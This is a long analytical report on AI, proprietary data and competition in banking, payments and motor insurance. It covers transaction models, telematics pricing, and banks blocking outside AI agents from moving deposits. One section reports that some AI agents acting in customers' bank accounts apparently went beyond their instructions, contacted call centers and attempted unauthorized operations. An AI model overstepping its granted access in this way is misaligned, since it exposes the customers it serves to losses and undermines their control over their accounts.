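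Nubank's results give a rough idea of the returns to data. With 20 million training examples, a model of 330 million parameters beat the old system by 0.62%. With 203 million examples, the gain was 1.25%. Ten times the examples doubled the gain, although other differences between the two versions may have contributed. A rival with a tenth of Nubank's examples could expect about half the improvement, a disadvantage it could survive.

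Larger models also made better use of the extra data. At Revolut, going from 10 million to 1 billion parameters raised the gain in credit scoring from 6.2% to 12.4% but barely changed the results for subscriptions. *CADENCE* (2026), an outside paper on forecasting business payments, makes the same point about Revolut's model.

More kinds of data did not always improve predictions. When Nubank tested combinations of three payment sources, two of them worked better than all three, because the model can take in only a limited amount of data and the third source displaced more useful payments.

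Old data helps even less. Revolut trained on 25 months of records, partly because older events reflect products and habits that no longer exist, and it keeps only the latest 6,500 events for its busiest users. This weakens the case that a bank's forty-year archive protects it. The archive is still useful for showing who defaulted in the 2008 crisis, which records from 2023 to 2025 can't do.

Computing power is a much lower barrier for these models than it was for BloombergGPT. Revolut trained its largest model on 32 Nvidia H100 chips in about two weeks, using about 11,000 chip-hours. Bloomberg used about 650,000 chip-hours on older chips. At $3 per chip-hour, Revolut's final training run would have cost about $32,000, not counting staff and failed experiments.

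General language models have not overtaken these systems the way GPT-4 overtook BloombergGPT. Braithwaite and colleagues tried two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 in place of their own model. Both did slightly worse, and they took 3.7 and 9 times as long to train. Most of the shortfall seems to come from the bulky text format, which left room for only 24 payments. Their own model did about as badly when they limited it to 28. The Qwen models were also small, so a stronger one might do better.

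### Card networks and payment processors

A bank has detailed records of its own customers. A card network or payment processor has less detailed records of far more people, across many banks and shops, and that breadth is useful against fraud.

Stripe, which processes payments for businesses, announced a model trained on tens of billions of transactions. Stripe first used it to detect card testing, in which criminals make many small purchases to find out which stolen card numbers still work. Stripe reported a 64% rise in its detection rate for attacks on large businesses. According to WhiteSight, a fintech research company, the rate rose from 59% to 97%, so the share of attacks missed fell from 41% to 3%. That change is far larger than any of the credit results. But Stripe's announcement doesn't include the number of legitimate payments blocked by mistake, and a system can catch more fraud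 simply by blocking more payments.

Mastercard's model is at an earlier stage. Flinter (2026), a Mastercard engineer, wrote in *Meet Mastercard’s new generative AI model* that it learns to predict future transactions from billions of past ones, with personal data removed. Current fraud systems often block rare, expensive purchases such as wedding rings. The new model is apparently better at letting them through, but Flinter gave no numbers.

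*TREASURE* (Yeh and Saini, 2025), a Visa paper, reports that its model improved detection of abnormal behavior by 111% over Visa's production systems. *TransactionGPT* (2025), also from Visa, reports a significant improvement over a "competitive production model".

### The lack of outside tests

Every result in the last four sections comes from a company testing its own model on its own data, usually against its own older system. Companies have little reason to publish failures, although Revolut did publish one in detecting money laundering.

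Outsiders can't easily check these claims. *Realism VS Accuracy* (2026), which compares forecasting methods, found only three public datasets with enough customers and long enough histories, all of card payments. *TAPES* (2026) uses five public datasets of payments and shopping, but for payment risk it relies on a private dataset with over 29 million examples.

The independent research that exists gives reason for caution about the newer methods. *Beyond Churn* (2026) cites broad comparisons in which tree-based models were often the best choice for medium-sized tables of data. In *Modeling Decisions in Blockchain Analytics* (2026), a tree-based model sorted blockchain accounts into ordinary users and types of bot with 87% accuracy, while the best transformer, the design behind language models, reached 82%. Blockchain accounts differ greatly from bank customers, and the dataset was presumably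 much smaller than Nubank's. Still, a mid-sized bank considering a model like nuFormer should probably check that its existing models are well built before replacing them.

### Missing records

A lender can't observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Suppose a bank accepts people with irregular income only if they have large savings. Its records will show that people with irregular income repay well, and a model trained on those records may treat irregular income as harmless. The German furniture shop had this problem too, since it turned away anyone with a predicted default rate above 10%.

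More payment data doesn't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid a loan. One way to find out is to lend to some applicants the bank would normally reject. A thousand such loans of $2,000 would lose $400,000 if a fifth of the borrowers paid nothing back. That loss would be negligible for JPMorgan but not for a small lender. Fraud systems have a milder version of the same problem, because a blocked payment can't become a confirmed fraud.

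Customers also split their money between firms. If someone's salary goes to an established bank and they move €200 a month to Revolut for travel, Revolut's model has detailed records of their holiday spending but not their rent. Nubank partly gets around this with records that customers choose to share from other institutions, which depends on their right to move their data. Card networks have payment records from several banks but lack salaries and balances, which matter for lending. When Ostroukhov and colleagues tested a small version of PRAGMA on credit scoring, its precision-recall score was 32% higher with facts about the account, such as its age and balance, than without them.

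The law also limits which data lenders can use. According to Berg and colleagues, German credit bureaus may use age, gender and past addresses, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars US bureaus from using. Regulators may also object to a model that infers banned data from permitted data, such as gender from shopping records. A model that can draw on every purchase runs into these rules more often than one with a few dozen approved inputs. *In data we trust?* (2026), a paper for financial supervisors, lists privacy, data quality and dependence on a few outside suppliers as further obstacles.

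### Who gains from payment data

Older banks have long had private records, and the German studies suggest that these are valuable in lending. But most of the firms publishing the strongest results with the new methods are young. Nubank and Revolut are little more than a decade old, and each has tens of millions of customers whose records are stored in modern systems. According to *Banks Are Building Private Models, But The Model Is Not The Moat*, an analysis by the consultancy Forrester, many institutions still receive customer data in overnight batches, and few have the data, staff and money to train such a model from scratch.

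The method is public. NVIDIA's *Why Financial Institutions Are Converging on Transaction Foundation Models* offers any institution a worked example to build from, and *EventGPT* (2026) comes with free code and a trained model. A large old bank could catch up within a few years if it cleaned up its records, but a small one could not because it has too few customers.

The young firms could themselves become entrenched incumbents. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), from the payments company Ant International, reports that adapting an existing fraud model to a new line of business worked 34.5% better than training the same design from scratch. A firm that dominates payments in one market could therefore enter another with a head start over local rivals. That would extend the data feedback loop across markets, and competition authorities that look at one market at a time could easily miss it.

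Smaller firms may be able to buy some of the benefit. Stripe sells fraud warnings for payments that other companies process. It also builds custom models by combining its network data with a client's own records. Bakouch's *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* reports that these models caught at least 15% more fraud for early users. FICO, the credit scoring company, also sells a model trained on payment sequences. Because the seller provides predictions but keeps the records, buyers depend on its price. Large businesses that use several payment companies can choose a neutral fraud supplier instead, and Forrester's *Stripe Sessions 2026* suggests they may prefer one to a supplier that also competes to process their payments.

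## Driving data and competition in motor insurance

Payment companies collect data automatically when they process payments, but a motor insurer has to persuade drivers to share data on how they drive, usually by offering a discount. Motor insurance is therefore a good place to study what private data is worth and who keeps the profit from it.

### How an insurer prices a driver

Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, describe the usual pricing rule in the United States. An insurer multiplies the state's base rate by factors for the driver, the vehicle, the location, the amount of cover, and the person's record of accidents, traffic violations and debts, then adds a loading for overheads and profit. With a base rate of $200, factors of 1.2, 1.1, 0.9, 1.5 and 0.9, and a loading of $60, six months of cover would cost about $381.

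Rivals can copy nearly all of an insurer's conventional pricing, because insurers have to file their pricing rules publicly in almost every state. Claims also go into industry databases, so a driver who causes a crash faces higher prices everywhere. But under conventional pricing, two neighbors of the same age with the same car and clean records will get the same quote, even if one of them brakes late and drives home at 2 a.m.

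Suppose half of a group of drivers cost $400 a year each in claims and the other half cost $800. Insurer B can't tell them apart and charges everyone $600, which just covers its claims. Insurer A learns to tell them apart and offers the safe drivers $550. They leave B, whose remaining customers cost $800 each and pay $600. B has to raise its price to $800 or lose $200 on every customer. Economists call B's problem adverse selection.

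A now earns $150 on each safe driver, who saves only $50. A can keep most of the gain because it only has to beat B's price. If a third insurer could also identify the safe drivers, competition would push their price down toward $400. The risky drivers pay $200 more either way. Patel points out in *It's still not magic* that the same pattern-finding that brings some people into the financial system also identifies those who are expensive to serve.

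### From sign-up to renewal

Insurers tell such drivers apart mainly through telematics, which prices insurance using records of how a person drives. In the program that Jin and Vasserman studied, new customers chose whether to join before they saw the prices for different levels of cover. Those who joined got an immediate discount and plugged a device into the car. For up to six months it recorded mileage, night driving, high speeds and harsh braking.

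Cover ran for six months at a time. Toward the end of each period the insurer sent a renewal price, which for monitored drivers reflected their score, and the driver could stay or leave. Scores kept predicting claims after the device was removed, so the insurer had learned something lasting about the driver that no other insurer could see.

Phone apps and internet-connected cars have largely replaced plug-in devices. A safe driver may save 30% or 40%, according to Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*, and a driver the insurer considers risky may save nothing.

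### Who joined, and who gained

Jin and Vasserman had an insurer's records of more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016, a period that includes the launch of the first major US monitoring program. They also worked out what the insurer's main competitors would have charged the same drivers.

Drivers who joined became 30% safer while the insurer monitored them, according to a difference-in-differences comparison of their claims during and after monitoring. An average group of 1,000 drivers made about 50 liability claims (claims for harm to other people) every six months, so this improvement would prevent about 15. The change in behavior explains 64% of the difference in risk between monitored and unmonitored drivers. The rest arises because drivers who were already safer were more likely to join.

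Still, most drivers refused. The average driver behaved as if monitoring cost them $93, whether because of privacy concerns, the effort of driving carefully or the bother of deciding. Without this reluctance, the program might have spread to almost everybody. The safest drivers would join, the insurer would conclude that the others were riskier and charge them more, the next safest would join, and so on. Competition also blocked this process, because drivers who faced a surcharge for refusing could go to another insurer.

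The insurer profited from the program in much the same way as insurer A did in the example. It could charge a safe driver less than its rivals did and still earn a higher markup, according to NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary of the study. Its rivals lost safe customers and profit. Net of those losses, the total gain was about $13 per driver per year, or 1.7% of the premium, and about two-thirds of it came from safer driving. Better pricing therefore accounted for less than $5 of the gain, and part of what the insurer earned from it was profit that its rivals lost.

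Jin and Vasserman calculated that the insurer could have profited more by offering a larger discount for joining, to attract more drivers, and then passing on less of the saving at renewal. This would have raised the total gain to about $21 per driver. The result is awkward for anyone who wants both more monitoring and a bigger share of the gain for safe drivers.

### If the insurer had to share its data

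Jin and Vasserman also simulated a rule that requires the insurer to share its monitoring data with rivals. Monitored drivers would pay less, because every insurer could then compete for the safe ones. But the insurer that runs the monitoring would have less reason to collect the data.

Suppose an insurer expects to earn an extra $120 from a safe driver because only it knows her score. It can offer her a discount of up to $120, more than the $93 needed to persuade the average driver to be monitored. If rivals could see the score and competition cut that extra profit to $20, the insurer would offer no more than $20, and she would probably refuse. In the simulation, the loss from having fewer monitored drivers outweighed the gain from lower prices.

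This is a serious argument against compulsory sharing, and a similar one comes up over bank records. But the simulation relies on estimates from three neighboring Midwestern states when the program was new. By 2017, insurers that together held over 60% of the market offered monitoring, and a phone app is cheaper than mailing each customer a device. Under a sharing rule today, an insurer would give up its own data but also receive data from most of its rivals. The simulation is therefore a better guide to how a rule would affect the next new kind of data than to how it would affect driving scores now.

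Insurers could also share only some of their data. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* gave reasons to doubt that close rivals would pool their data, but *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) shows that, in its model, there is always a partial-sharing contract that makes every firm better off. One version gives each firm an equal gain and prevents any firm from profiting by misreporting. The guarantee covers only the firms, so a deal could benefit every insurer while drivers pay more.

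Rivals could also pay for the data. In *Data Sales and Data Dilution*, Liu, Ma and Veldkamp (2025) argue that subscriptions give data sellers more market power than one-off sales, but are better for consumers because they preserve the incentive to invest in good data. An insurer that could charge its rivals for driving scores would similarly have a reason to keep collecting them.

### Root and Lemonade against Progressive

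Root and Lemonade are the best-known American start-ups that promised to beat older insurers with AI. Root prices car insurance mainly on data from the driver's phone. Lemonade sells home, renters, pet and car insurance and uses AI heavily in sales and claims. Progressive, an insurer founded in 1937, has run its own driving-monitoring program for more than a decade.

The table shows their results for the third quarter of 2026, based on Edgeman's *Root Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026), Hemenway's *Insurtech Lemonade Posts $43.7M Loss for Q3* (2026), The Vindicator's *Mayfield Village-based insurer earns $2.54B* (2026) and FinancialContent's *5 must-read analyst questions from Progressive’s Q3 earnings call* (2026).

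| | Progressive | Root | Lemonade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $23.2 billion | $381 million | $336 million |
| Net profit | $2.54 billion | $14 million | −$44 million |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 11% | 4% | −13% |
| Growth in premiums over a year | 4% | −8% | 34% |

Root and Lemonade are still far smaller than Progressive. At its latest rate, Root would collect about $1.4 billion in premiums a year, about 0.5% of what US car insurers collected in 2017 and a smaller share of today's larger market. Progressive had about a sixth of the market in 2024. Lemonade's premiums across all its products total $1.55 billion a year. Progressive (2025) reported $7.0 billion in premiums written in October 2025 alone, so it takes in about as much in a week as Lemonade does in a year. The companies measure premiums slightly differently, but the gaps are too wide for that to matter.

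Root's strongest evidence for its technology is its loss ratio, the share of premiums spent on claims, which was 61.1%, within its target range of 60% to 65%. But an insurer can also lower its loss ratio by charging everybody more, so a low ratio doesn't prove that it is good at finding safe drivers.

Root's return to profit has little to do with better sorting of drivers by risk. Its combined ratio, which is claims plus expenses as a percentage of premiums, fell from 102.1 in the third quarter of 2025 to 92.1 in the second quarter of 2026. A ratio below 100 means a profit on insurance. But claims and the cost of handling them barely changed, from 66.5% of premiums, according to Coverager's *Root reports Q3 2025 results*, to 66%, according to Coverager's *Root reports Q2 2026 results*.

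Most of the improvement had other causes. Root cut its quarterly sales and marketing spending from $40.6 million to $25 million. The 2025 quarter also included a $17 million charge for share rights that Root had granted to Carvana, the online car dealer that sells its policies. The spending cut and the charge each account for four or five points of the ratio.

Lemonade has kept growing, but it still loses money. The loss ratio on its car insurance improved by 16 points to 76% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Insurance Business' *Lemonade reports record Q3 growth and path toward profitability*. Cueto (2026) reported in *Lemonade posts premium growth but still losing money* that a year later its overall loss ratio was rising again. Lemonade expects its first quarter of positive adjusted earnings, a measure that leaves out several real costs, at the end of 2026.

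Lemonade's clearest gain from AI is in handling claims. The cost had fallen to 7% of premiums by the third quarter of 2025, and the company expected to halve it, according to Insurance Journal's *Lemonade Books Q3 Net Loss of $37.5 Million* (2025). Halving it would save roughly $54 million a year on current premiums; Lemonade lost $123 million in the first nine months of 2026. Lemonade also said that AI had turned claims handling from a variable expense into a nearly fixed one. If so, AI should eventually help Progressive more, because Progressive can spread that expense over far more policies.

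Progressive's third-quarter profit fell 3%, but Recamara (2026), in *Progressive’s Q3 profit slips 3% despite better underwriting margin*, attributed the fall to investment losses. The company's combined ratio improved to 88.7, so it earned about 11 cents on each dollar of premium before investment income, compared with about 3 cents at Root.

Other large insurers are putting more pressure on Progressive than the start-ups are. Its premium growth slowed from 21% in 2024 to 5% by the summer of 2026, and its rival GEICO was advertising heavily again (Recamara, 2026, *Progressive posts 12% decline in net income*). Root faced the same pressure. Its chief executive, Alex Timm, said large insurers had increased their marketing, lowered average premiums and "competed more aggressively for growth" (Hemenway, 2026, *Auto Insurer Root Reverses Q3 Loss Last Year With $14M Net Income*). Root responded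 by passing up new customers who would have cost too much to win.

Root began rolling out a new pricing model in the fourth quarter and expects it to improve predictive power more than any of its previous updates. Timm said the model could lower average premiums by a couple of points and should benefit Root mostly by attracting more customers. These are forecasts, but they fit the idea that once several insurers can predict risk better, they pass much of the gain on to safe drivers.

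### Carmakers as rival owners of driving data

An insurer gets driving data only from drivers who join its program, while a carmaker can collect it from every connected car it sells, whichever company insures the driver.

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused General Motors (GM) of collecting drivers' locations and driving behavior from millions of vehicles without their informed consent. GM had sold the data to consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on individuals, and insurers used those files to set prices or refuse cover. The FTC's final order, issued in January 2026, bars GM from giving such data to these agencies for five years and requires it to get drivers' consent before collecting the data.

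If the sales had continued, any insurer could have bought a driving record without persuading the driver to join a program. That would have reduced the advantage that Jin and Vasserman measured. The order protects drivers' privacy, but it probably also protects insurers that have spent years collecting their own data.

If a driver agrees, carmakers can still share driving data and choose which insurer gets it. Root is testing a program with Hyundai. In January 2026 Lemonade introduced a policy for Tesla owners that costs about half as much per mile when Tesla's software is driving. Tesla also sells its own insurance in some states, so it can both supply data to insurers and compete with them.

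Self-driving cars would strengthen the carmakers' position, because crash risk would depend more on the software than on the person in the car. A driver's braking score would lose much of its value, and the best evidence about that risk would belong to the company that runs the software. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) notes that these companies have trade secret rights over the data their vehicles generate, but argues that governments could require them to share pooled, anonymous safety data. Insurers could use it to compare one company's cars with another's.

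### Chatbots, brokers and shares

In February 2026 Insurify, an American comparison site, launched an app inside ChatGPT that lets people compare car insurance quotes. Shares in insurance brokers, who find cover for clients and usually earn a commission on it, fell on February 9, with Willis Towers Watson down about 12% and Aon and Arthur J. Gallagher down between 9% and 10%.

The fall was an odd response to that product, because all three firms mainly serve businesses. A hospital chain needs someone to negotiate terms with several insurers and argue over large claims, and a tool that compares car policies does little of this. Investors may have been betting on what later tools would do, but that is not evidence that the firms have lost business.

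Aon, an insurance broker, completed its $17 billion purchase of USI, another broker, in November 2026, according to headlines on the page of Insurance Journal's *Root Auto Insurance Is Now Available in Maine* (2026). The purchase shows that Aon's managers were confident enough to expand, but they could be wrong. Falling commissions or departing clients would be better evidence of harm to brokers.

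Root's sales also suggest that software is not yet replacing intermediaries. Partners such as Carvana brought in 52% of its new business in the third quarter, up from 44% a year earlier. But Root had cut back its direct advertising, which alone would raise the partners' share.

The greater threat from chatbots may be to insurers that depend on customers not shopping around. Jin and Vasserman estimated that the average driver gave up $284 a year by not switching to a better offer, more than a third of a typical year's liability premium. Customers would keep much of that money if an AI agent checked prices at every renewal. Timm accepted that such agents could lead more customers to leave, but argued that Root was well placed because it already served people who use comparison sites.

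Progressive's customers are shopping around at a record rate, and the company is keeping fewer of them. Its chief executive, Tricia Griffith, blamed high prices and expected more customers to stay once the market settled, according to FinancialContent. She also said that insurance sales rules make it complicated to let AI agents sell policies, and that Progressive would be cautious. Drivers facing higher bills would look for a better price even without AI, though the record rate could also be an early effect of it.

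### Life, health and commercial insurance

There is much less evidence outside motor insurance. The American life insurer John Hancock rewards customers for recorded exercise and other healthy behavior, but a reward can attract people who were already healthy. Jones, Molitor and Reif found this problem in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (2019), a randomized trial with nearly 5,000 university employees. Participants already had lower medical costs than non-participants before the program began, and the program had no significant effect on costs. Monitored drivers did become safer, but that result may not carry over to health.

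Life insurers are also less able to keep what they learn to themselves. Collard-Wexler (2019), in *Discussion of “Buying Data from Consumers”*, pointed out that insurance has always required information, such as medical records for life cover. Any life insurer can ask an applicant for the same records. In US health insurance, federal law stops insurers from charging individuals more because they are ill, so insurers gain much less from better prediction.

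In commercial insurance, researchers have looked most closely at cover against cyberattacks, where data on past losses is scarce. *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) reports interviews with people in the industry about creating a shared dataset. None thought it would work or felt comfortable contributing, and one actuary considered even the application forms proprietary.

Forcing insurers to share their data might not help. Barreto, Reinert and colleagues (2023), in *Duopoly insurers' incentives for data quality*, modeled two cyber insurers that decide how many policies to sell and how much to spend on accurate claims data. In some cases both would invest if they could keep their data private, but at most one would if they had to share it, because the other could use its rival's data for free. Jin and Vasserman reached a similar conclusion by simulation, but they started from real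 drivers' choices, while this model is purely theoretical. Two of the four researchers behind the model worked for a Swedish insurer, Länsförsäkringar, which a sharing rule could affect.

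## AI agents and the money left in low-interest accounts

Banks profit from inattentive depositors much as insurers profit from drivers who never compare prices at renewal. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, while other accounts open to households pay 3.3% to 5.0%, according to the investment firm Apollo's note *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* A household with $9,000 in checking therefore gives up at least $288 a year, about what the average driver in Jin and Vasserman's study lost by not switching insurers. An AI agent could collect that interest for the customer by moving the deposit, but in October 2026 several of the largest US banks and brokers blocked outside agents from doing so.

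### Why low-paying accounts are so profitable

Banks don't have to pay depositors the market rate, because most depositors stay anyway. In *Banking on Deposits* (2021), Drechsler, Savov and Schnabl found that when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raises its interest rate by one percentage point, the average bank's interest costs rise by only a little over a third of a point.

Suppose a bank pays 35% of the market rate on $100 of deposits. When the market rate is 1%, it pays 35 cents and keeps 65 cents. At 4%, it pays $1.40 and keeps $2.60. Its branches and staff cost about the same either way, so the deposit franchise is worth most when rates are high, which is also when customers gain most by moving their money.

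Some customers do leave, but it is hard to tell whether the bank's low rates drove them away or the bank had fewer loans to make and so needed fewer deposits. *The Deposits Channel of Monetary Policy* (2017) separates the two explanations by comparing branches of the same bank in different counties, since a bank can collect deposits in one county and lend them in another. When the Fed raised rates, branches with few local competitors raised their deposit rates less than the bank's other branches did, and lost more deposits. So a bank with market power will let its attentive customers leave in order to keep paying the others very little.

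Banks have much of this power because customers seldom switch. Changing banks means redirecting a salary and every automatic bill, for a gain of perhaps $288. Telling people about better rates does little to make them switch. *Testing the Effectiveness of Consumer Financial Disclosure* (Adams, Hunt and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 120,000 customers of UK savings providers, most of whom stayed in low-paying accounts whatever message they received.

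If an AI assistant reads a customer's account and recommends a better one, the customer may still not move the money. An assistant that moves the money itself removes the step where people give up.

### ChatGPT, Muse and Apollo's warning

OpenAI let ChatGPT users link their bank accounts in May 2026. In August, the German bank Scalable Capital went further and let customers set up savings plans and place trades through ChatGPT, Claude or Grok (Hong 2026, *You don't want rogue agents*). Customers had to approve each trade, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money.

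In September, Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that sends emails and books travel. Users can link their financial accounts through Plaid, a data aggregator that connects bank accounts to other companies' apps. Muse can then read their balances, transactions, investments and mortgage details and give advice.

Reading an account is the easy part of moving idle cash to one that pays more interest. An agent also has to estimate how much the customer needs for bills, choose a better account, pass the identity checks to open it, transfer the money, and bring some of it back before the rent is due. One way to transfer the money is to log in with the customer's password, which lets the agent do anything the customer can do in the account.

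By the start of October, Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, had warned that Muse and similar assistants could soon move households' cash into higher-paying accounts automatically. In this scenario, banks would lose cheap deposits to accounts that pay more, which can hurt even a sound bank. The phrase "agentic bank run" is therefore a little misleading, since depositors in an ordinary bank run rush to withdraw because they fear that the bank will fail.

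### What the banks blocked

On October 13 Jamie Dimon told analysts that JPMorgan would not let just any outside agent into its systems. Bank of America described its own limits in a CNBC interview the next day. Citigroup and Charles Schwab took similar positions that week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, gives the fullest account of the banks' reasons.

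| Firm | What it blocks | What it still allows | Its reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Outside agents that use a customer's login, including through some services that share logins | Data sharing through open banking providers, with the customer's permission | Agents could go rogue, and sharing logins is insecure |
| Citigroup | Outside agents that log in or make transactions | Read-only access through certain open banking providers | To protect accounts and information |
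| Bank of America | Agents' access to consumer deposits, in part | Reading balances through authorized connections | Liability for payments an AI authorizes is unsettled, and a person should approve money leaving |
| Charles Schwab | Unauthorized agents, including Muse | Reading balances through authorized connections | To control how customers prove their identity, and the service they get |

Morgan Stanley also blocked outside agents, although it had not seen any rogue ones, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026).

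On October 22 Axios reported that outside agents had been operating in customers' accounts at major banks and that some appeared to have gone beyond their instructions. Some had contacted the banks' call centers. The customers had let the agents use their logins, although many banks require customers to sign in themselves. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. In November, 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), a Chinese-language report on a speech by Fed governor Michael Barr, also described agents attempting unauthorized operations in retail accounts at large banks.

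The argument has since shifted toward who pays when an agent makes a mistake. JPMorgan executives said customers could be liable if an agent using their login did something they didn't want. Dunya News carried a similar comment from a person in the banking industry, who said a payment does not count as unauthorized if the customer shared the login. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on December 7 that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for agents are unfair.

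### Security or self-interest?

The banks do have a security problem. They struggle to tell whether a person or software is using an account, and a shared password doesn't limit how much an agent can send or to whom. Meta is working with Sierra, an AI customer service company, on a standard called Poppy that would let an agent identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission. If banks adopted a standard like this, the security argument for blocking agents completely would be much weaker.

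Hong cites weaker evidence, a Cloud Security Alliance note on a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly helped criminals breach at least 27 organizations and take more than 600,000 credit card records. Banning customers' own assistants from logging in would not have stopped the criminals' agents.

The banks also have a commercial motive. Albu reports that lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more. JPMorgan is building a cash sweep, Smart Cash, and Schwab is rolling out a tool called Charley. JPMorgan also says it is working on a safer way to give agents access. If a customer's agent can use it to send money to another bank's savings account, security will look like the better explanation, but if the agent can only move money into Smart Cash, the wish to keep deposits will seem more likely.

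The blocks probably protect deposits less than they seem to. In the US, the receiving bank can usually pull money from a customer's old account once the customer has linked the two, so nobody has to log in to the old bank to make the transfer. A savings bank that welcomed agents could let them start transfers from its side, and JPMorgan would see an ordinary debit. (Whether the law requires banks to admit agents, and what they may charge for data, is a separate dispute.)

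Few customers seem to have noticed any of this. Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, gets a daily count of blocked agents and said "it's not many". PYMNTS reports that Schwab blocks Muse dozens of times a week, which is few for a firm with tens of millions of accounts.

### What the $47 billion figure assumes

Albu reports Apollo's figures for the three banks with the most to lose, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Together they hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, equal to 16% of their liabilities. Apollo estimates that paying 3% on these deposits would cost the banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings.

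Apollo sells credit and retirement products, which compete with bank deposits for people's savings, so it has a reason to describe deposits as fragile. Its multiplication is correct, but the result applies only if all of those dollars start to earn 3%. Apollo's warning was about households, but many of the deposits belong to businesses, which need cash on hand for payroll and often get free banking services in return for leaving it there. Banks can also deduct the interest they pay from their taxable income, so if the earnings figure is profit after tax, the loss would be a little over a third of it at the 21% federal rate.

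If a tenth of the money moved and the banks replaced it at 3%, the cost would be $4.8 billion a year, or about 5% of earnings. The banks could instead pay more to keep that money, but they would have to offer the higher rate to everyone, since they can't easily tell which customers are about to leave. Raising the rate by 0.3 points on all $1.6 trillion would also cost $4.8 billion a year. So if only a tenth of the money is at risk, the banks are better off letting it go than raising rates by more than 0.3 points.

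Banks have more reason to raise rates as more customers pay attention. If half of the money would otherwise leave, replacing it would cost $24 billion. The banks would do better to raise the rate for everyone, including customers who don't use AI agents, if paying 1.5% or less would keep the money. The deposit franchise could therefore survive the early years of AI agents with little damage, then shrink quickly once enough people use them.

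A bank can soften this by offering the better rate only to customers who ask for it. JPMorgan's sweep may serve that purpose, though agents would make asking effortless.

### Yu'e Bao

The closest precedent for moving money suddenly becoming easier is from China. In June 2013 Alipay, Ant's payment app, launched Yu'e Bao, a money market fund (a fund that holds very short-term, low-risk assets). Customers could invest as little as one yuan with a few taps in an app they already used, and could withdraw or spend the money at any time. In early 2014 the fund paid more than 6% a year, while an ordinary current account paid about 0.35%. After nine months it had 81 million users and more than 500 billion yuan.

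*FinTech as a Financial Liberator* (Buchak, Hu and Wei, 2021) compared Chinese banks with different levels of exposure to Alipay, before and after the launch of its money market fund, Yu'e Bao. The more exposed banks lost more deposits and responded by launching similar funds that paid market rates. People in places where Alipay was popular may have been more willing to leave their banks for other reasons, but the comparison is still good evidence that an easy alternative can force banks to pay more interest.

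At its peak in 2018, the money market fund Yu'e Bao held only about 1.7 trillion yuan, less than 3% of Chinese household deposits. By then, regulators and the fund's managers had begun to limit how much people could hold and how fast they could withdraw it. In its early years, the fund put most of its money back into banks as large deposits at negotiated rates, so banks as a group kept most of the funding but paid far more for it.

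The comparison with the US is imperfect. Chinese regulators still capped deposit rates in 2013, so the banks couldn't match Yu'e Bao, while JPMorgan can raise its rates at any time. Americans have also had money market funds since the 1970s, and those who care most about interest have already moved their money.

### Digital banking and the rise in US interest rates

Banking apps made it easier for Americans to move money well before AI agents could. *Destabilizing Digital "Bank Walks"* (Koont, Santos and Zingales, 2023) compared how deposits at digital banks (those with a well-used mobile app) and more traditional banks responded to changes in the Fed's rate. When the rate rose, deposits left the digital banks faster, and those banks' deposit costs rose more. Koont and colleagues call this a "walk" because the money leaves over months rather than in a panic.

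Part of that difference may come from the kind of customers each bank attracts. People who choose a bank for its app may watch interest rates more closely, and might have moved their money anyway.

Money that leaves low-interest accounts might go to online banks. *Monetary Policy Transmission Through Online Banks* (Erel, Liebersohn and colleagues, 2023) finds that for each percentage point the Fed added to interest rates, online banks raised their deposit rates by about 0.3 points more than traditional banks did. During the 2022 rate rises, online banks gained deposits while traditional banks lost them.

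Schwab went through something like Apollo's scenario without AI. It earns much of its income by holding clients' uninvested cash at a low rate. As interest rates rose, clients moved that cash into money market funds, many of them Schwab's own. Schwab's bank deposits fell from more than $440 billion at the end of 2021 to about $290 billion two years later, and it had to borrow at higher rates to fill the gap. Partly as a result, its profit fell from $7.2 billion in 2022 to $5.1 billion in 2023. Schwab therefore has more reason than most firms to want "control" over the tools that handle its clients' cash.

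### Why the money may stay where it is

Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, names technical hurdles and depositors' inertia as obstacles to AI agents moving deposits en masse any time soon.

The technical hurdles are in moving money safely. Most US bank transfers still take a day or more, so an agent that keeps a checking account nearly empty has to predict bills several days ahead. A single mistake could cost the customer a $35 overdraft fee, more than a year's extra interest on $1,000. These hurdles look temporary, because faster payment networks exist and current models are well able to do the forecasting.

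Customers' habits may last longer. An agent can overcome a customer's inertia only if the customer sets it up and trusts it. Suppose 30% of a bank's customers use an AI assistant, half of them link their accounts, a third of those let it move money, and it moves 60% of their idle cash. If these customers hold typical balances, only 3% of the bank's idle deposits would leave. For the three big banks, that would be $48 billion, and replacing those deposits at 3% would cost about $1.4 billion a year. All four assumed shares are guesses, but each one below 100% shrinks Apollo's figure.

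Surveys don't show how fast those percentages could rise. PYMNTS found that 37% of AI "power users" treat AI as their main tool for managing money, but power users are by definition unusual. Consumers in its research also wanted an agent to ask permission before completing a purchase. If they want the same for transfers, the customer approval that Bank of America requires may not be much of an obstacle, since tapping "yes" takes far less effort than opening an account and moving the money by hand.

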